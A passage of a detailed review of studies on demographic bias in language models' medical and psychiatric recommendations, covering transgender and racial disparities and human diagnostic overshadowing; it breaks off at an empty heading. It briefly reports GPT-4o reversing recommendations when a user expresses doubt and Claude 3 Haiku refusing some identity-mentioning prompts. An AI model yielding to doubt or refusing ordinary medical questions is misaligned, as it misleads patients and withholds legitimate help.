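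Four of the seven models, the two from OpenAI and the two from Google, put the transgender patient first significantly more often for HIV testing, testing for sexually transmitted infections and mental health care. Most models preferred the cisgender patient for gynaecology and breast care, though Grok 3 mini showed no significant bias in those services. Most models also leaned towards cisgender patients for prostate examinations.

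A control experiment added symptoms to the profiles. A doctor had rated each symptom as high or low urgency. Both patients in a pair received symptoms of the same urgency, so neither had a stronger claim. The bias shrank but did not disappear. Real requests for an appointment usually include symptoms, so this smaller effect is the better estimate of the bias in practice.

Asking the models to explain their choice moved several of them closer to an even split in gynaecology and prostate care, but increased the preference for transgender patients in mental health. GPT-4o, for example, wrote that the choice should depend on the severity of the crisis and that it had no information about this, then chose the transgender patient because "transgender individuals often face unique mental health challenges". The researchers caution that such explanations may not be a model's real reasons.

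These results are weaker evidence of pathologisation than they first appear. Both patients were already waiting for a mental health crisis service, so their identity didn't cause the model to refer them to psychiatry. Going first in that queue is also an advantage, and the forced choice may have magnified a slight preference, as it did in Havinga's tests. The gynaecology result shows a clearer harm, because a transgender man with a uterus needs the same care as a cisgender woman but could wait longer for it. Llama 3 70B explained one choice to pass over a transgender man for an ultrasound scan partly by saying that hormones or surgery might have lowered his risk, although it had no information that he had received either.

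### Reviewers find many errors with and without an identity

Chang and colleagues judged whole answers instead of counting referrals. They worked with specialists in LGBTQIA+ health to write 38 prompts, ranging from one-line questions to full clinical notes. Twenty-one mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, and the other 17 were matching versions without one. Medically trained reviewers assessed the answers of four models from 2024 for safety, privacy, accuracy and bias.

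Depending on the model, 43% to 62% of answers were inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, compared with 47% to 65% when it didn't. Inaccuracy was the most common fault in both groups. Mentioning an identity did not make answers worse overall, mainly because the models made so many mistakes anyway.

Reviewers flagged bias more often in answers to prompts that mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, and they describe it as more severe. When a prompt described a man with a runny nose and a cough who had male sexual partners, Claude 3 Haiku suggested considering sexually transmitted infections and cited his partners as a reason to suspect COVID-19. It didn't suggest sexually transmitted infections for the matching patient, whose prompt didn't mention male partners. This is the same kind of mistake as an unneeded psychiatric referral, but it relies on a different stereotype.

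The study is too small to settle whether identity makes answers worse. A single answer changes a model's percentage by about five or six points, which is more than the gap between the two ranges. Four of the prompts with an identity had no matching version without one, and two of those four deliberately pushed the model towards one view of puberty blockers. Refusals complicate the comparison because Claude 3 Haiku refused three prompts with an LGBTQIA+ identity and none without, and refusals didn't count as inappropriate. The reviewers could also see the identity in each prompt, which may have made them look harder for bias.

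### Tests of newer models

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran the emergency test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and 32 labels. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels. The researchers compare this with 41–73% for similar groups in GPT-4o, and conclude that GPT-5 was no better and seemed worse on several measures.

The comparison with GPT-4o needs caution. The 2024 preprint contains two figures that round to 41% and 73%, but it describes them as increases over the control, for transgender men and for unhoused patients. If these are the same figures, the retest compares an increase with a total rate. Still, a rate of 100% means the clinical details no longer made any difference to the answer. GPT-5 also recommended less advanced testing for several marginalised groups while rating their cases as more urgent. If the same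 patients were recommended both more psychiatric care and less advanced testing, that would be closer to diagnostic overshadowing than anything in the earlier results.

In 2026, another team gave 100 of these emergency cases to OpenEvidence, a system that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US doctors use daily. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* reports that OpenEvidence's answers were consistent across 20 labels on triage, tests and treatment but "diverged sharply" on mental health screening. Decisions about triage, tests and treatment follow widely accepted rules. Whether to screen an emergency patient's mental health is more a matter of judgement, which may leave more room for the label to influence the answer.

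Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, tested ChatGPT 5.3 in March 2026 with 50 real questions that people had sent to therapists. They asked each question three times in its original form, three times with a statement that the writer was straight, and three times with a statement that the writer was, for example, lesbian, bisexual or transgender. The practical advice was broadly the same, but the comments on identity were not:

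| Questions where the answer ... | No identity | Straight | LGBTQIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentioned the writer's identity | 1 | 2 | 39 |
| emphasised it unnecessarily | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| treated the writer unfairly because of it | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first row is weak evidence of bias. Few people announce that they are straight when they ask for help, while someone who opens with "I am a lesbian" may well want the answer to take it into account. The second row is stronger evidence. When a gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, ChatGPT suggested social pressure, past rejection and a habit of using humour as a shield, none of which he had mentioned. The answers to the straight and unlabelled versions of this question didn't mention identity.

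In another case, a lesbian mother asked how to help her daughter, who had severe depression and obsessive thoughts. All three answers offered the mother emotional support but gave practical advice only if she asked again. Callihoo and colleagues did not find this problem when the same question mentioned no identity. This is only one of 50 questions, and they counted a fault if it appeared in any of the three answers, which raises all the totals. But it shows how sympathy for a patient's identity can replace the help the patient asked for.

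All these writers had sought help with their mental health, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT 5.3 would send a transgender patient with back pain to a psychiatrist.

### Is extra screening a harm or a help?

Recommending more mental-health assessments for transgender and gay patients might be good medicine if these patients have more depression and doctors often overlook it. GPT-4o gave much the same justification when Omar and colleagues questioned it for the preprint. They accept that higher rates of depression may explain part of the pattern, but argue that the increase in recommendations is too large for this to be the whole explanation.

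A large gap in recommendations doesn't by itself refute the defence, because a moderate difference in illness rates can produce an all-or-nothing difference in recommendations. For example, if an assessment is worthwhile whenever the chance of depression is above 20%, and the chance is 8% in one group and 24% in another, a model with no other information about the patients would correctly recommend an assessment for everyone in the second group and nobody in the first.

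But the models also had the patient's complaint, history and examination findings, and physicians who read the same details in the example cases saw no need for a mental-health assessment. Differences in risk between groups also don't explain why the word "heterosexual" sometimes led models to recommend one, since heterosexual people aren't a high-risk group. And if models were responding to risk, they should not have recommended fewer referrals for Black transgender women with dizziness.

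Screening guidelines support the defence less than one might expect. In 2023 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises American doctors, recommended screening all adults for depression in primary care. A model that followed this advice would also suggest screening for patients whose identity isn't stated. By that standard, the model's fault in primary care would be failing to recommend screening for everyone else. Removing the recommendation for transgender patients would make the model fairer but wouldn't improve its advice.

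Screening, mental health assessment and emergency care are different recommendations. A screening questionnaire takes a few minutes, whereas an assessment may involve a specialist and a long wait. The models were asked only whether an assessment was indicated, and the vignettes didn't specify what it would involve or when it would take place.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) calls any change in a model's answer "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserves "potential bias" for changes caused by details that do not clinically justify them. Income and housing, for instance, should not affect how urgent a case is judged to be unless they alter its severity or the available history. A detail that is irrelevant to urgency could still be relevant to another decision. Being transgender has no bearing on the urgency of a back injury, but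 it might be a reason to ask a patient about discrimination at a routine check-up.

Omar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o would withdraw its recommendations when challenged. They chose 40 cases in which it had recommended an assessment for a labelled patient but not for the control. In 30 cases it cited the patient's identity or circumstances, and it withdrew 20 of those recommendations. In the other 10 it gave different reasons, and it withdrew four. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary of the published paper, reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. In the preprint, that percentage applies only to the 30 cases in which GPT-4o cited identity or circumstances, and the figure for all 40 is 60%.

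These reversals might mean that the recommendations had no sound basis, or that GPT-4o changes its answer when a user expresses doubt, a common failing of chat models. The researchers could have tested this by challenging it on recommendations that physicians considered correct and checking whether it withdrew those just as often.

Vignettes can't show whether the extra assessments help or harm, because there are no real patients to follow afterwards. Omar and colleagues warn of stigma, lost trust and attention diverted from physical illness, but an assessment might also find unnoticed depression. A trial could compare benefit and harm by offering every patient the same short questionnaire, with and without a model's advice, and counting both the cases of depression found and the physical diagnoses missed or delayed.

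## Do models give different psychiatric diagnoses to different groups?

Models mostly give every group the same psychiatric diagnosis when the case is clear. However, in one study of ambiguous cases, ten models diagnosed depression far more often in Black and Latine (gender-neutral for Latino and Latina) patients than in white patients, but some of the study's results are so odd that its clinical texts need checking.

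Suppose 100 women and 100 men describe the same tiredness and poor appetite. If a model diagnoses a mental disorder in 60 of the women and 40 of the men, it labels women as ill more often, which is the kind of bias the probing studies look for. If it instead diagnoses depression in all the women and an eating disorder in all the men, it labels both groups as ill equally often, but it could still harm patients because the two disorders need different treatment. Most studies of psychiatric diagnosis instruct the model to name a disorder, so they can detect only differences in which disorder it names.

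### Is the patient ill at all?

Ahsan and colleagues also tested whether a small open model, OLMo, rated hospital patients as being at risk of depression. To change a patient's race without editing the notes, they gave the model the sentence "The patient is Black." or "The patient is White." and copied its internal activity from that sentence into its processing of the notes, a technique called activation patching. The model rated Black patients as being at higher risk than white patients. Since the notes were the same, this is closer to pathologisation than to a swap between diagnoses. But the test covered only one small model, and US figures differ on whether Black adults have slightly more or slightly less mental illness than white adults.

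Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, compared models' judgements with people's own depression scores. People with a history of major depression in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam described something they were looking forward to, usually in about 30 words. The researchers trained classifiers built on seven language models to predict from the transcripts who had scored 10 or more on a standard depression questionnaire. They balanced the training data by age, gender and severity so that an uneven sample would not cause any differences in accuracy. The effect of gender on accuracy varied from model to model, while age had a larger and more consistent effect. This test can't isolate the effect of a stated identity, because women and men may talk about their plans differently.

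### Anorexia or depression

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, ran the largest test of which diagnosis a model chooses. They wrote 1,152 vignettes, each with a clinical text and a header describing the patient. The headers covered every combination of two genders, four racial or ethnic groups, three age groups, high or low income, fluent or limited English, and urban or non-urban home, for 192 patients in all. Each patient appeared with both a clear and an ambiguous case of anorexia, and each case was written in three styles.

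Ten models from five companies read every vignette. They included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model, but no Gemini or GPT-5 model. In the clear cases, practically every answer was anorexia, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, the answers depended heavily on the header:

| Patients in ambiguous cases | Diagnosed with depression | Diagnosed with anorexia |
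|---|---|---|
| White | 25% | 25% |
| Black | 62% | 16% |
| Latine | 71% | 7% |
| Asian | 15% | 46% |
| Men | 49% | 30% |
| Women | 37% | 18% |
| High income | 40% | 27% |
| Low income | 46% | 20% |

The paper doesn't state the depression rate for Asian patients, but it can be calculated from the other figures. The remaining patients were diagnosed with avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder (restricted eating without concern about weight) or something else, such as adjustment disorder or atypical anorexia.

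McCalla and colleagues report odds ratios for depression of 6.09 for Black patients and 9.57 for Latine patients, compared with white patients and adjusted for the other characteristics. They describe these groups as "over 6 times" and "over 9 times" more likely to receive the diagnosis, but this confuses odds with probabilities. In the table, the rate for Black patients is 2.5 times the rate for white patients, and the rate for Latine patients is 2.9 times as high. Odds ratios are much larger than ratios of probabilities when an outcome is common, as depression was here.

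The income result fits a stereotype, which McCalla and colleagues cite, of anorexia as an illness of thin, white, affluent girls. The race and gender results don't fit it. Asian patients received the diagnosis nearly twice as often as white patients, and men received it more often than women. McCalla and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from general internet text to associate Asian people with thinness or dietary restriction, and that chat training may have overcorrected a stereotype about gender. Their experiment tests neither explanation.

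### The effect of allowing one answer

Each model had to give only the most likely psychiatric diagnosis, without explaining it, saying how confident it was, or asking about the patient's weight. "No disorder" was not an option, so the lower rates of both anorexia and depression among women don't mean that the models rated women as healthier. By subtraction, about 45% of women and 21% of men received some other diagnosis.

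The instruction also gave three examples of the answer format, the first two of which were major depressive disorder and anorexia. Every vignette came with the same examples, so they can't by themselves explain a difference between groups. They may have made uncertain models more likely to give these two answers and less likely to give the less familiar food intake disorder.

McCalla and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 to reduce random variation, but this also magnifies small preferences because it raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling them all to add up to one. Suppose a model would normally choose depression over anorexia 60% of the time for one patient and 40% of the time for another. At 0.1, those figures become about 98% and 2%. The preference is real, but a model that could list both diagnoses would probably do so for both patients.

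McCalla and colleagues acknowledge that limiting models to a single answer may exaggerate the differences. They chose this format because long answers are hard to compare across models and some automated intake and triage systems require a single category.

### A zero that is hard to explain

None of the 720 answers about white women gave a diagnosis of depression. White patients as a whole received that diagnosis in about 25% of 1,440 answers, so white men must have received it about half the time. In McCalla and colleagues' separate analysis by race and gender, the odds ratio for Black men compared with white men is 0.48, so Black men were less likely to receive a diagnosis of depression. The headline figure of 6.09 comes entirely from the women.

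Combining the published rates and odds ratios gives rough figures for all eight groups. Only those for white patients follow directly from the published counts.

| | Men diagnosed with depression | Women diagnosed with depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 0% |
| Black | about 35% | about 90% |
| Latine | about 90% | about 50% |
| Asian | about 20% | about 10% |

If every patient had the same clinical text, replacing "white" with "Black" raised the rate for women from 0% to about 90% and lowered it for men. A general association between Black patients and depression can't explain these opposite shifts. An association between white women and eating disorders could explain part of the 0% rate for white women, especially since atypical anorexia counts as "other". But white women received fewer anorexia diagnoses than white men (odds ratio 0.33).

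The low temperature makes a zero less surprising in any single model, but zeros in ten models that otherwise disagreed a lot are much more surprising. The smaller Llama model diagnosed depression in 62% of all ambiguous cases and the larger one in 25%, yet neither diagnosed it in a white woman.

A simpler explanation would be that the clinical text differed between groups. McCalla and colleagues state that it was identical "character-for-character" within each matched pair, and that a script inserted it under each header. However, the paper describes the ambiguous cases inconsistently. The methods section gives examples in which patients "seem preoccupied with monitoring intake" and still worry about gaining weight. The ambiguous case printed in full describes a patient who "denies preoccupation with food or weight", has an unremarkable body image, and became withdrawn, with flat affect,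 after a stressful event. This case suggests depression at least as much as anorexia.

The two descriptions could come from different writing styles, which would not bias the comparison because every group received the styles equally. But if the script assigned the descriptions unevenly to the groups, it could have produced the strange pattern in the table without any bias in the models. McCalla and colleagues say that all the vignettes are on the project's page at the Open Science Framework, a public repository. Readers can check this explanation by comparing the ambiguous vignettes for a white woman and a Black woman in the same writing style, with the headers removed. Unless the texts turn out to be identical, the odds ratios of 6.09 and 9.57 are weak evidence of racial bias.

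This problem is less likely to affect the income result. Every combination of race and gender included equal numbers of high- and low-income patients, so texts that differed only by race and gender would not have created the income gap. The same is true of the finding that patients with limited English had somewhat higher odds of a depression diagnosis (odds ratio 1.22).

Even if the texts were identical for all groups, the study would contain far fewer than 1,152 distinct cases. There would be only one ambiguous clinical text per writing style, or three in total. The narrow confidence interval around 6.09 (5.13 to 7.24) would then reflect thousands of answers about those three texts, and would be little guide to how the models would respond to others.

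The ambiguous cases also have no correct answer. McCalla and colleagues treat a shift from anorexia to depression as a missed eating disorder, but a clinician could reasonably prefer depression in the case they print in full. The comparison can therefore show unequal treatment without showing which group received the worse diagnosis.

### Severity in patients who already have a diagnosis

Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, also studied eating disorders, but the patients' diagnoses were fixed. They took 30 published case descriptions, 22 of anorexia and 8 of bulimia, and made four versions of each, in which the patient was a woman or a man living with a female or a male partner. ChatGPT-4 played a clinical psychologist and filled in two questionnaires three times for each version, one about eating disorder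 symptoms and one about quality of life. This produced 720 completed questionnaires.

| Average score | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder symptoms (0–6, higher is worse) | 5.61 | 5.65 |
| Mental quality of life (0–100, higher is better) | 15.1 | 12.8 |

Neither gender nor sexual orientation affected the symptom scores, but this is weak evidence of fairness because nearly all the scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference. ChatGPT-4 scored these patients about 1.6 points higher than real patients with eating disorders score themselves.

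Men received a lower score for mental quality of life, and Schnepper and colleagues call this a bias because no earlier research shows such a difference in real patients. The evidence is weak, because the p-value is 0.04 and this is the only significant result of six tests, so it would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple testing. The significant estimate also applies to heterosexual patients, among whom men scored about 3 points lower than women, while the gap among gay and lesbian patients was about 1 point. Researchers usually consider a difference of at least 3 to 9 points on this scale to matter to a patient, though Schnepper and colleagues point out that people with eating disorders improve by only 1 to 6 points over two years of treatment.

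In Schnepper and colleagues' study, sexual orientation made no significant difference to either questionnaire, whereas in Omar and colleagues' emergency cases, labelling a patient gay or lesbian made models recommend more mental health assessments. These results are compatible because Schnepper and colleagues never labelled anyone as gay, and indicated orientation only by mentioning a boyfriend, girlfriend, husband or wife. Their patients also had a serious mental disorder in every version, so ChatGPT-4 did not have to infer whether one was present.

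Schnepper and colleagues repeated the test with MentaLLaMA, a smaller model trained for mental health tasks. It couldn't handle a whole questionnaire at once. When they gave it one question at a time, its answers varied too much between rounds to analyse, so the results are not evidence for or against bias.

### The same diagnosis, but different treatment

Patients can receive the same diagnosis but different care. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025), by Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude, examined diagnosis and treatment separately. According to TechTarget, the researchers gave Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and a medical model called NewMes-15 ten psychiatric cases covering five diagnoses. One version of each case left out the patient's race, one implied it and one stated it.

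According to the summary in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025), the diagnoses stayed mostly the same across the three versions, but the treatment recommendations often changed when the patient was African American. Gershengoren (2025), a psychiatrist, describes the same pattern in *Generative AI*, a commentary on recent papers. McCalla and colleagues describe the treatment plans as inferior when the case stated or implied the patient's race. TechTarget reports that the bias scores for treatment were highest for schizophrenia and anxiety. One of its examples is guardianship, which gives someone else the legal power to make decisions for the patient.

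The stable diagnoses don't necessarily contradict McCalla and colleagues' results, because the ten models in that study also agreed on the clear cases. When a case has a recognisable diagnosis, race is unlikely to change the label much, but it can still affect the many decisions about medication, therapy and supervision. An audit that checked only the diagnosis would have missed most of the bias that Bouguettaya and colleagues found.

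The study used only ten cases, an average of two per diagnosis, and people compared the plans qualitatively by judging whether one was worse than another. Judges can notice an unjustified guardianship proposal, which a multiple-choice test would miss unless it listed guardianship as an option. However, the measured size of the bias depends on the judges. The results are better evidence that such differences occur than of how often they occur.

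### Personality disorders, ADHD and other diagnoses

Chansiri and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on borderline and narcissistic personality disorder. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* reports that both models showed gender bias, particularly against women. The test measured how strongly the models associated each condition with women or men, and treated equal probabilities as the ideal. That standard is questionable for disorders that are more common in one sex.

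Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, adapted this test for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Their benchmark was data from Dutch clinics, where 61% of the adults with ADHD were women, rather than equality between women and men. They gave GPT-4o sentences describing symptoms, based on Reddit posts, and had it match each one with "women", "men" or the irrelevant word "basketball". Another version used women's and men's first names instead of "women" and "men".

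| Symptoms | Matched with "women" | Matched with a woman's name | Women in the Dutch clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 80% | 39% | 59% |
| Inattentive and hyperactive | 93% | 61% | 61% |

The figures leave out answers of "basketball". Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that, because people have traditionally thought of ADHD as a male condition, explicit gender words may trigger training against bias, which then overcorrects. But the order of the options could also explain the difference. "Women" always came before "men", while the man's name always came before the woman's. A model that favoured the first option would therefore choose more women in the version with gender words and more men in the version with names. The researchers acknowledge they can't rule this out.

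What counts as bias also depends on the reference figures. Most studies find 1.6 to 2 men with ADHD for every woman, the reverse of the Dutch sample. GPT-4o matched 61% of combined symptoms with women's names, which agrees almost perfectly with the Dutch clinic figures but would look like a strong bias towards women when compared with the older ratios. Neither set of figures is clearly right, since doctors may have overlooked ADHD in women, and people who attend a clinic may differ from those who don't.

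Pendse and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test using 97 training cases from the American Psychiatric Association. Each case has a known correct diagnosis, so researchers can distinguish a wrong diagnosis from one that merely differs between groups, which they can't do with McCalla and colleagues' ambiguous cases. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a test, apparently this one, that varied names, pronouns and descriptions across 39 demographic groups. According to Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan, Pendse and colleagues found both differences between groups and plain errors. Some of the models' diagnoses, such as paranoid schizophrenia and sexual aversion disorder, are no longer in the DSM.

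*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, cites a study by Ito and colleagues in which GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity. That study covered general medicine rather than psychiatry, and a model can be equally accurate across groups but still give them different diagnoses. For example, it could misdiagnose 10% of cases in each of two groups, but mistake depression for schizophrenia in one and schizophrenia for depression in the other.

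Clinicians have tended to diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients whose symptoms would lead to a diagnosis of a mood disorder in white patients. McCalla and colleagues found that models favour depression for Black patients, but their vignettes described eating problems, so they don't test the choice between depression and schizophrenia. For gender, their study and those by Schnepper and colleagues and by Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan compare only women and men, so they can't show whether a model would diagnose a psychotic or personality disorder more readily in a transgender patient than in anyone else with the same symptoms.

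## What harm to patients has been documented?

Most of the documented harm comes from human clinicians. Doctors have missed physical illnesses in people with psychiatric diagnoses, attributed women's heart symptoms to stress, and diagnosed schizophrenia in Black patients who may have had a mood disorder. The evidence on language models comes mainly from written test cases, which can show that a model's recommendations are biased but not whether they harmed patients.

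### How a label hides a physical illness

Molloy, Brand and colleagues (2021), in *Seeing the complete picture*, reviewed six interview studies of diagnostic overshadowing in people with mental illness. The studies covered 75 health professionals and 53 patients in the UK, Australia, Norway and Puerto Rico. Put together, their accounts suggest how staff come to miss a physical illness:

1. Staff learn of the psychiatric diagnosis from the patient, the notes or a colleague. One professional described a man with recurring abdominal pain whom staff introduced to each other as "a known schizophrenic".
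2. They examine the patient less thoroughly. Some fear violence, and some are short of time because their emergency department has a four-hour limit. Agitation or disorganised thinking can also make it hard to take a history.
3. They attribute the pain to the mental illness.
4. They order no further tests, because the pain now seems to have an explanation.
5. The patient gets treatment late, which can lead to complications, as Nash, D'Astoli and Molloy (2024) warn in *Preventing diagnostic overshadowing to improve the physical health*.

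Prejudice only partly explains this harm. Some patients struggled to explain their pain because they couldn't tell whether it was physical or psychological. The professionals tended to blame their own lack of mental health training, while the patients blamed negative attitudes. Some patients hid their diagnosis so that doctors would take them seriously, but doctors may then not know what medication they take.

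The case of the man with abdominal pain comes from *Diagnostic Overshadowing and Other Challenges Involved in the Diagnostic Process* (Shefer, Henderson and colleagues, 2014), an interview study in which 18 doctors and 21 nurses at four British hospitals recalled misdiagnoses and delays of varying seriousness. Interviews can show how the error happens, but not how often. Molloy and colleagues also cite an Australian survey in which 83.2% of people with complex mental health problems said they had been treated unfairly when they sought help for a physical problem, though unfair treatment is a much broader category than a missed illness.

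The error may also be less common than is commonly believed. *Diagnostic Overshadowing of Psychological Disorders in People With Intellectual Disability* reviewed 25 studies of a related mistake, in which clinicians attribute signs of a mental disorder to a patient's intellectual disability. A third of the studies found no overshadowing, and the review rated the evidence as low quality.

A stated identity can start the same sequence, but the clinician has to assume that a woman is anxious, or that a transgender man is mentally unwell, before attributing the pain to that condition. The interviews were about people who already had a psychiatric diagnosis, so they don't show how often clinicians make this assumption.

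### Women's heart symptoms

The psychologists Gabrielle Chiaramonte and Ronald Friend tested the assumption about women in a study of medical trainees, published in 2006. They later repeated the experiment with 87 internists and 143 family physicians. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that signs of heart disease are attributed to stress* (2008) gives the results of the repeat experiment.

Each doctor read about either a 47-year-old man or a 56-year-old woman, ages at which the two have an equal risk of coronary heart disease. Both patients had many symptoms and risk factors. Half of the versions added that the patient had recently been through a stressful event and appeared anxious. In those versions, the doctors treated women and men very differently:

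| Decision when the case mentioned stress | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed coronary heart disease | 15% | 56% |
| Referred to a cardiologist | 30% | 62% |
| Prescribed heart medication | 13% | 47% |

Mentioning stress led the doctors to interpret a woman's chest pain, breathlessness and irregular heartbeat as psychological. They regarded the same symptoms in a man as physical with or without it. The researchers found no evidence of bias when stress wasn't mentioned, so the doctors weren't simply assuming that women rarely have heart disease, and the age difference between the two patients can't easily explain the result.

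Anxiety disorders are more common in women, which might justify some of the gap in diagnoses but not the gap in referrals. As Chiaramonte stressed, doctors who suspect anxiety still need to rule out heart disease. The researchers had found nearly identical results among medical and physician assistant students, so clinical experience didn't seem to narrow the gaps.

If a model behaved like these doctors, a test that changed only the patient's gender could miss the bias unless the case also mentioned stress. Even so, *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* found that GPT-4o attributed women's symptoms to anxiety or panic disorder more often than men's in 4 of the 11 heart cases where its accuracy differed by gender.

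Doctors can also miss heart disease in women without attributing the symptoms to anxiety. *Females at a Clear Disadvantage with Postoperative Myocardial Infarction Symptoms* (Guethoff, Kraft and colleagues, 2024) studied whether surgeons recognise a heart attack after an operation. Across 205 responses to an online case, respondents recognised it 55.6% of the time when the patient was a man and 32.0% of the time when the patient was a woman. But 76% started heart tests for the woman, compared with 94% for the man, so many who missed her heart attack at first would still have had a chance to find it. Routine testing can therefore reduce the harm from a biased first impression.

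### Schizophrenia and mood disorders in Black patients

Black people in the United States are about 2.4 times as likely as white people to be diagnosed with schizophrenia, according to a meta-analysis by Olbert and colleagues summarised in *The weaponization of medicine*. *Examining racial disparity in psychotic disorders related ambulatory care visits* found that Black patients had nearly twice the odds of this diagnosis in outpatient visits between 2010 and 2015. In the same data, they were less likely to be diagnosed with schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with mood symptoms. This pattern is consistent with clinicians noticing the psychosis but overlooking the mood symptoms.

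A difference in diagnoses could also reflect a real difference in illness. *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* (2018) notes that Black Caribbean migrants to England have had higher rates of psychosis than white English people for more than 60 years, and that poverty and discrimination are among the proposed causes.

Researchers have compared diagnoses by clinicians who knew a patient's race with assessments by experts who didn't, to separate misdiagnosis from real illness. In *Influence of patient race and ethnicity on clinical assessment*, Gara, Vega and colleagues (2012) studied 610 patients at six US medical centres. The experts judged whether each patient had a serious mood disorder. After the researchers adjusted for this judgement and for age, sex, income, education and site, Black patients still had 2.7 times white patients' odds of a clinical diagnosis of schizophrenia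 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.1). Black and white patients did not differ significantly in the overall severity of depression and mania.

Black patients had more severe psychosis, which may explain part of the gap. But mood disorders can also cause hallucinations and delusions, and clinicians are supposed to rule them out before diagnosing schizophrenia. *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* interprets the results as a sign that clinicians give psychotic symptoms too much weight when the patient is Black.

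The same study used routine screening at outpatient clinics in New Jersey to look for missed depression. Among patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, 8 of 43 Black patients (19%) and 2 of 80 white patients (3%) had questionnaire scores suggesting moderately severe or severe depression. The result fits the theory but rests on ten people, and earlier research suggests that only half to two-thirds of people with such scores have major depression.

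*Race, Gender, and Psychiatrists' Diagnosis and Treatment of Major Depression* found no such bias. Psychiatrists assessed an elderly patient whose symptoms were the same in every version, and 81% diagnosed major depression, with no significant difference by the patient's race or gender. The bias may arise while clinicians gather information, which a standardised case can't detect because it gives every psychiatrist the same facts. In earlier work by Strakowski and colleagues, clinicians were more likely to leave mood symptoms out of their assessments of Black patients, even though a structured interview had found those symptoms. But information gathering probably isn't the whole explanation, since structured interviews didn't significantly reduce the gap in Olbert and colleagues' meta-analysis.

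Vignettes used to test language models also supply all the facts, whereas a chatbot that interviews a patient has to choose what to ask and could miss depression by never asking about mood.

Wrongly diagnosing schizophrenia in a patient with a mood disorder can do serious harm. The patient may take antipsychotic drugs, which can cause weight gain, diabetes and movement disorders, while the mood disorder goes untreated. Clinicians may also expect less of the patient, because the outlook for schizophrenia is usually worse than for mood disorders.

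Patients with the same diagnosis can receive different treatment. *Differences in schizophrenia treatments by race and ethnicity*, an analysis of 224,212 adults' health records, found that Black, Hispanic and Asian patients with depression or bipolar disorder were more likely than white patients to receive antipsychotics and less likely to receive antidepressants or mood stabilisers. These records can't show which prescriptions were mistakes. Still, the pattern resembles Bouguettaya and colleagues' finding that models kept the diagnosis but changed the treatment when a patient was African American.

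### Transgender patients and unrelated complaints

Transgender patients call their version of the problem "trans broken arm syndrome", because a clinician may relate even a broken arm to the patient's gender. PinkNews' *What is ‘trans broken arm syndrome’* (2025) describes a 2023 study from Virginia Commonwealth University in which nearly a third of transgender and gender-diverse respondents had experienced it. The researchers' definition covers both blaming a complaint on the patient's gender or transition and asking invasive, unnecessary questions about it, so the share whose complaint a clinician misattributed could be well below a third.

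*Systemic transphobia and ongoing barriers to healthcare for transgender and nonbinary people* analyses posts under the hashtag #TransHealthFail. The most common complaint in its category of pathologising behaviour was that clinicians blamed hormones for symptoms that had begun before the patient took any. Some clinicians advised the patient to reduce or stop the hormones. It is reasonable to ask about hormones, since they can have side effects such as acne from testosterone, but blaming them for an older symptom is unreasonable and may leave the real cause unexamined.

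In interviews for *Perception of violence by transvestigender people in Brazil*, transgender people said that health workers often treated them as having mental disorders and struggled to recognise needs beyond mental health care. Interviews and hashtags attract people with something to report, so they can show what kinds of harm occur but not how common it is.

Chang and colleagues cite survey figures showing that 16% of LGBTQIA+ people reported discrimination in health care and 18% had avoided care for fear of mistreatment. These figures cover broader problems and don't show how often clinicians treated an identity as an illness. Avoiding care can still be dangerous, and an illness that no doctor sees won't be recorded as a misdiagnosis.

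In the Virginia study, patients who were more open with clinicians about their identity were more likely to report the problem. Like the psychiatric patients who hid their diagnosis, a transgender patient may therefore have to choose between being open and being taken seriously.

### Missed depression in men

Lin and colleagues worry that models might overlook depressed men. McCalla and colleagues cite research showing that human clinicians already diagnose depression more often in women than in men with identical symptoms or equivalent questionnaire scores. Depressed men may become irritable, aggressive or dependent on alcohol or drugs, but the usual criteria and questionnaires focus on sadness and hopelessness.

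A man's depression can be missed before he sees a doctor. In *Mental Health Literacy of Depression*, a survey of the British public, 20.8% of respondents said that a man described as having symptoms of depression did not have a mental disorder, compared with 10.1% for a woman. Friends and relatives who don't recognise an illness are unlikely to suggest getting help.

This error is harder to notice than an unnecessary referral. A woman who gets a psychiatric referral for chest pain knows about it and can object, but a depressed man whose doctor treats only his poor sleep may never learn that the doctor missed his depression. If a model repeated this error, a count of excess mental health referrals would not reveal it.

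### Why harm from a model would be hard to find

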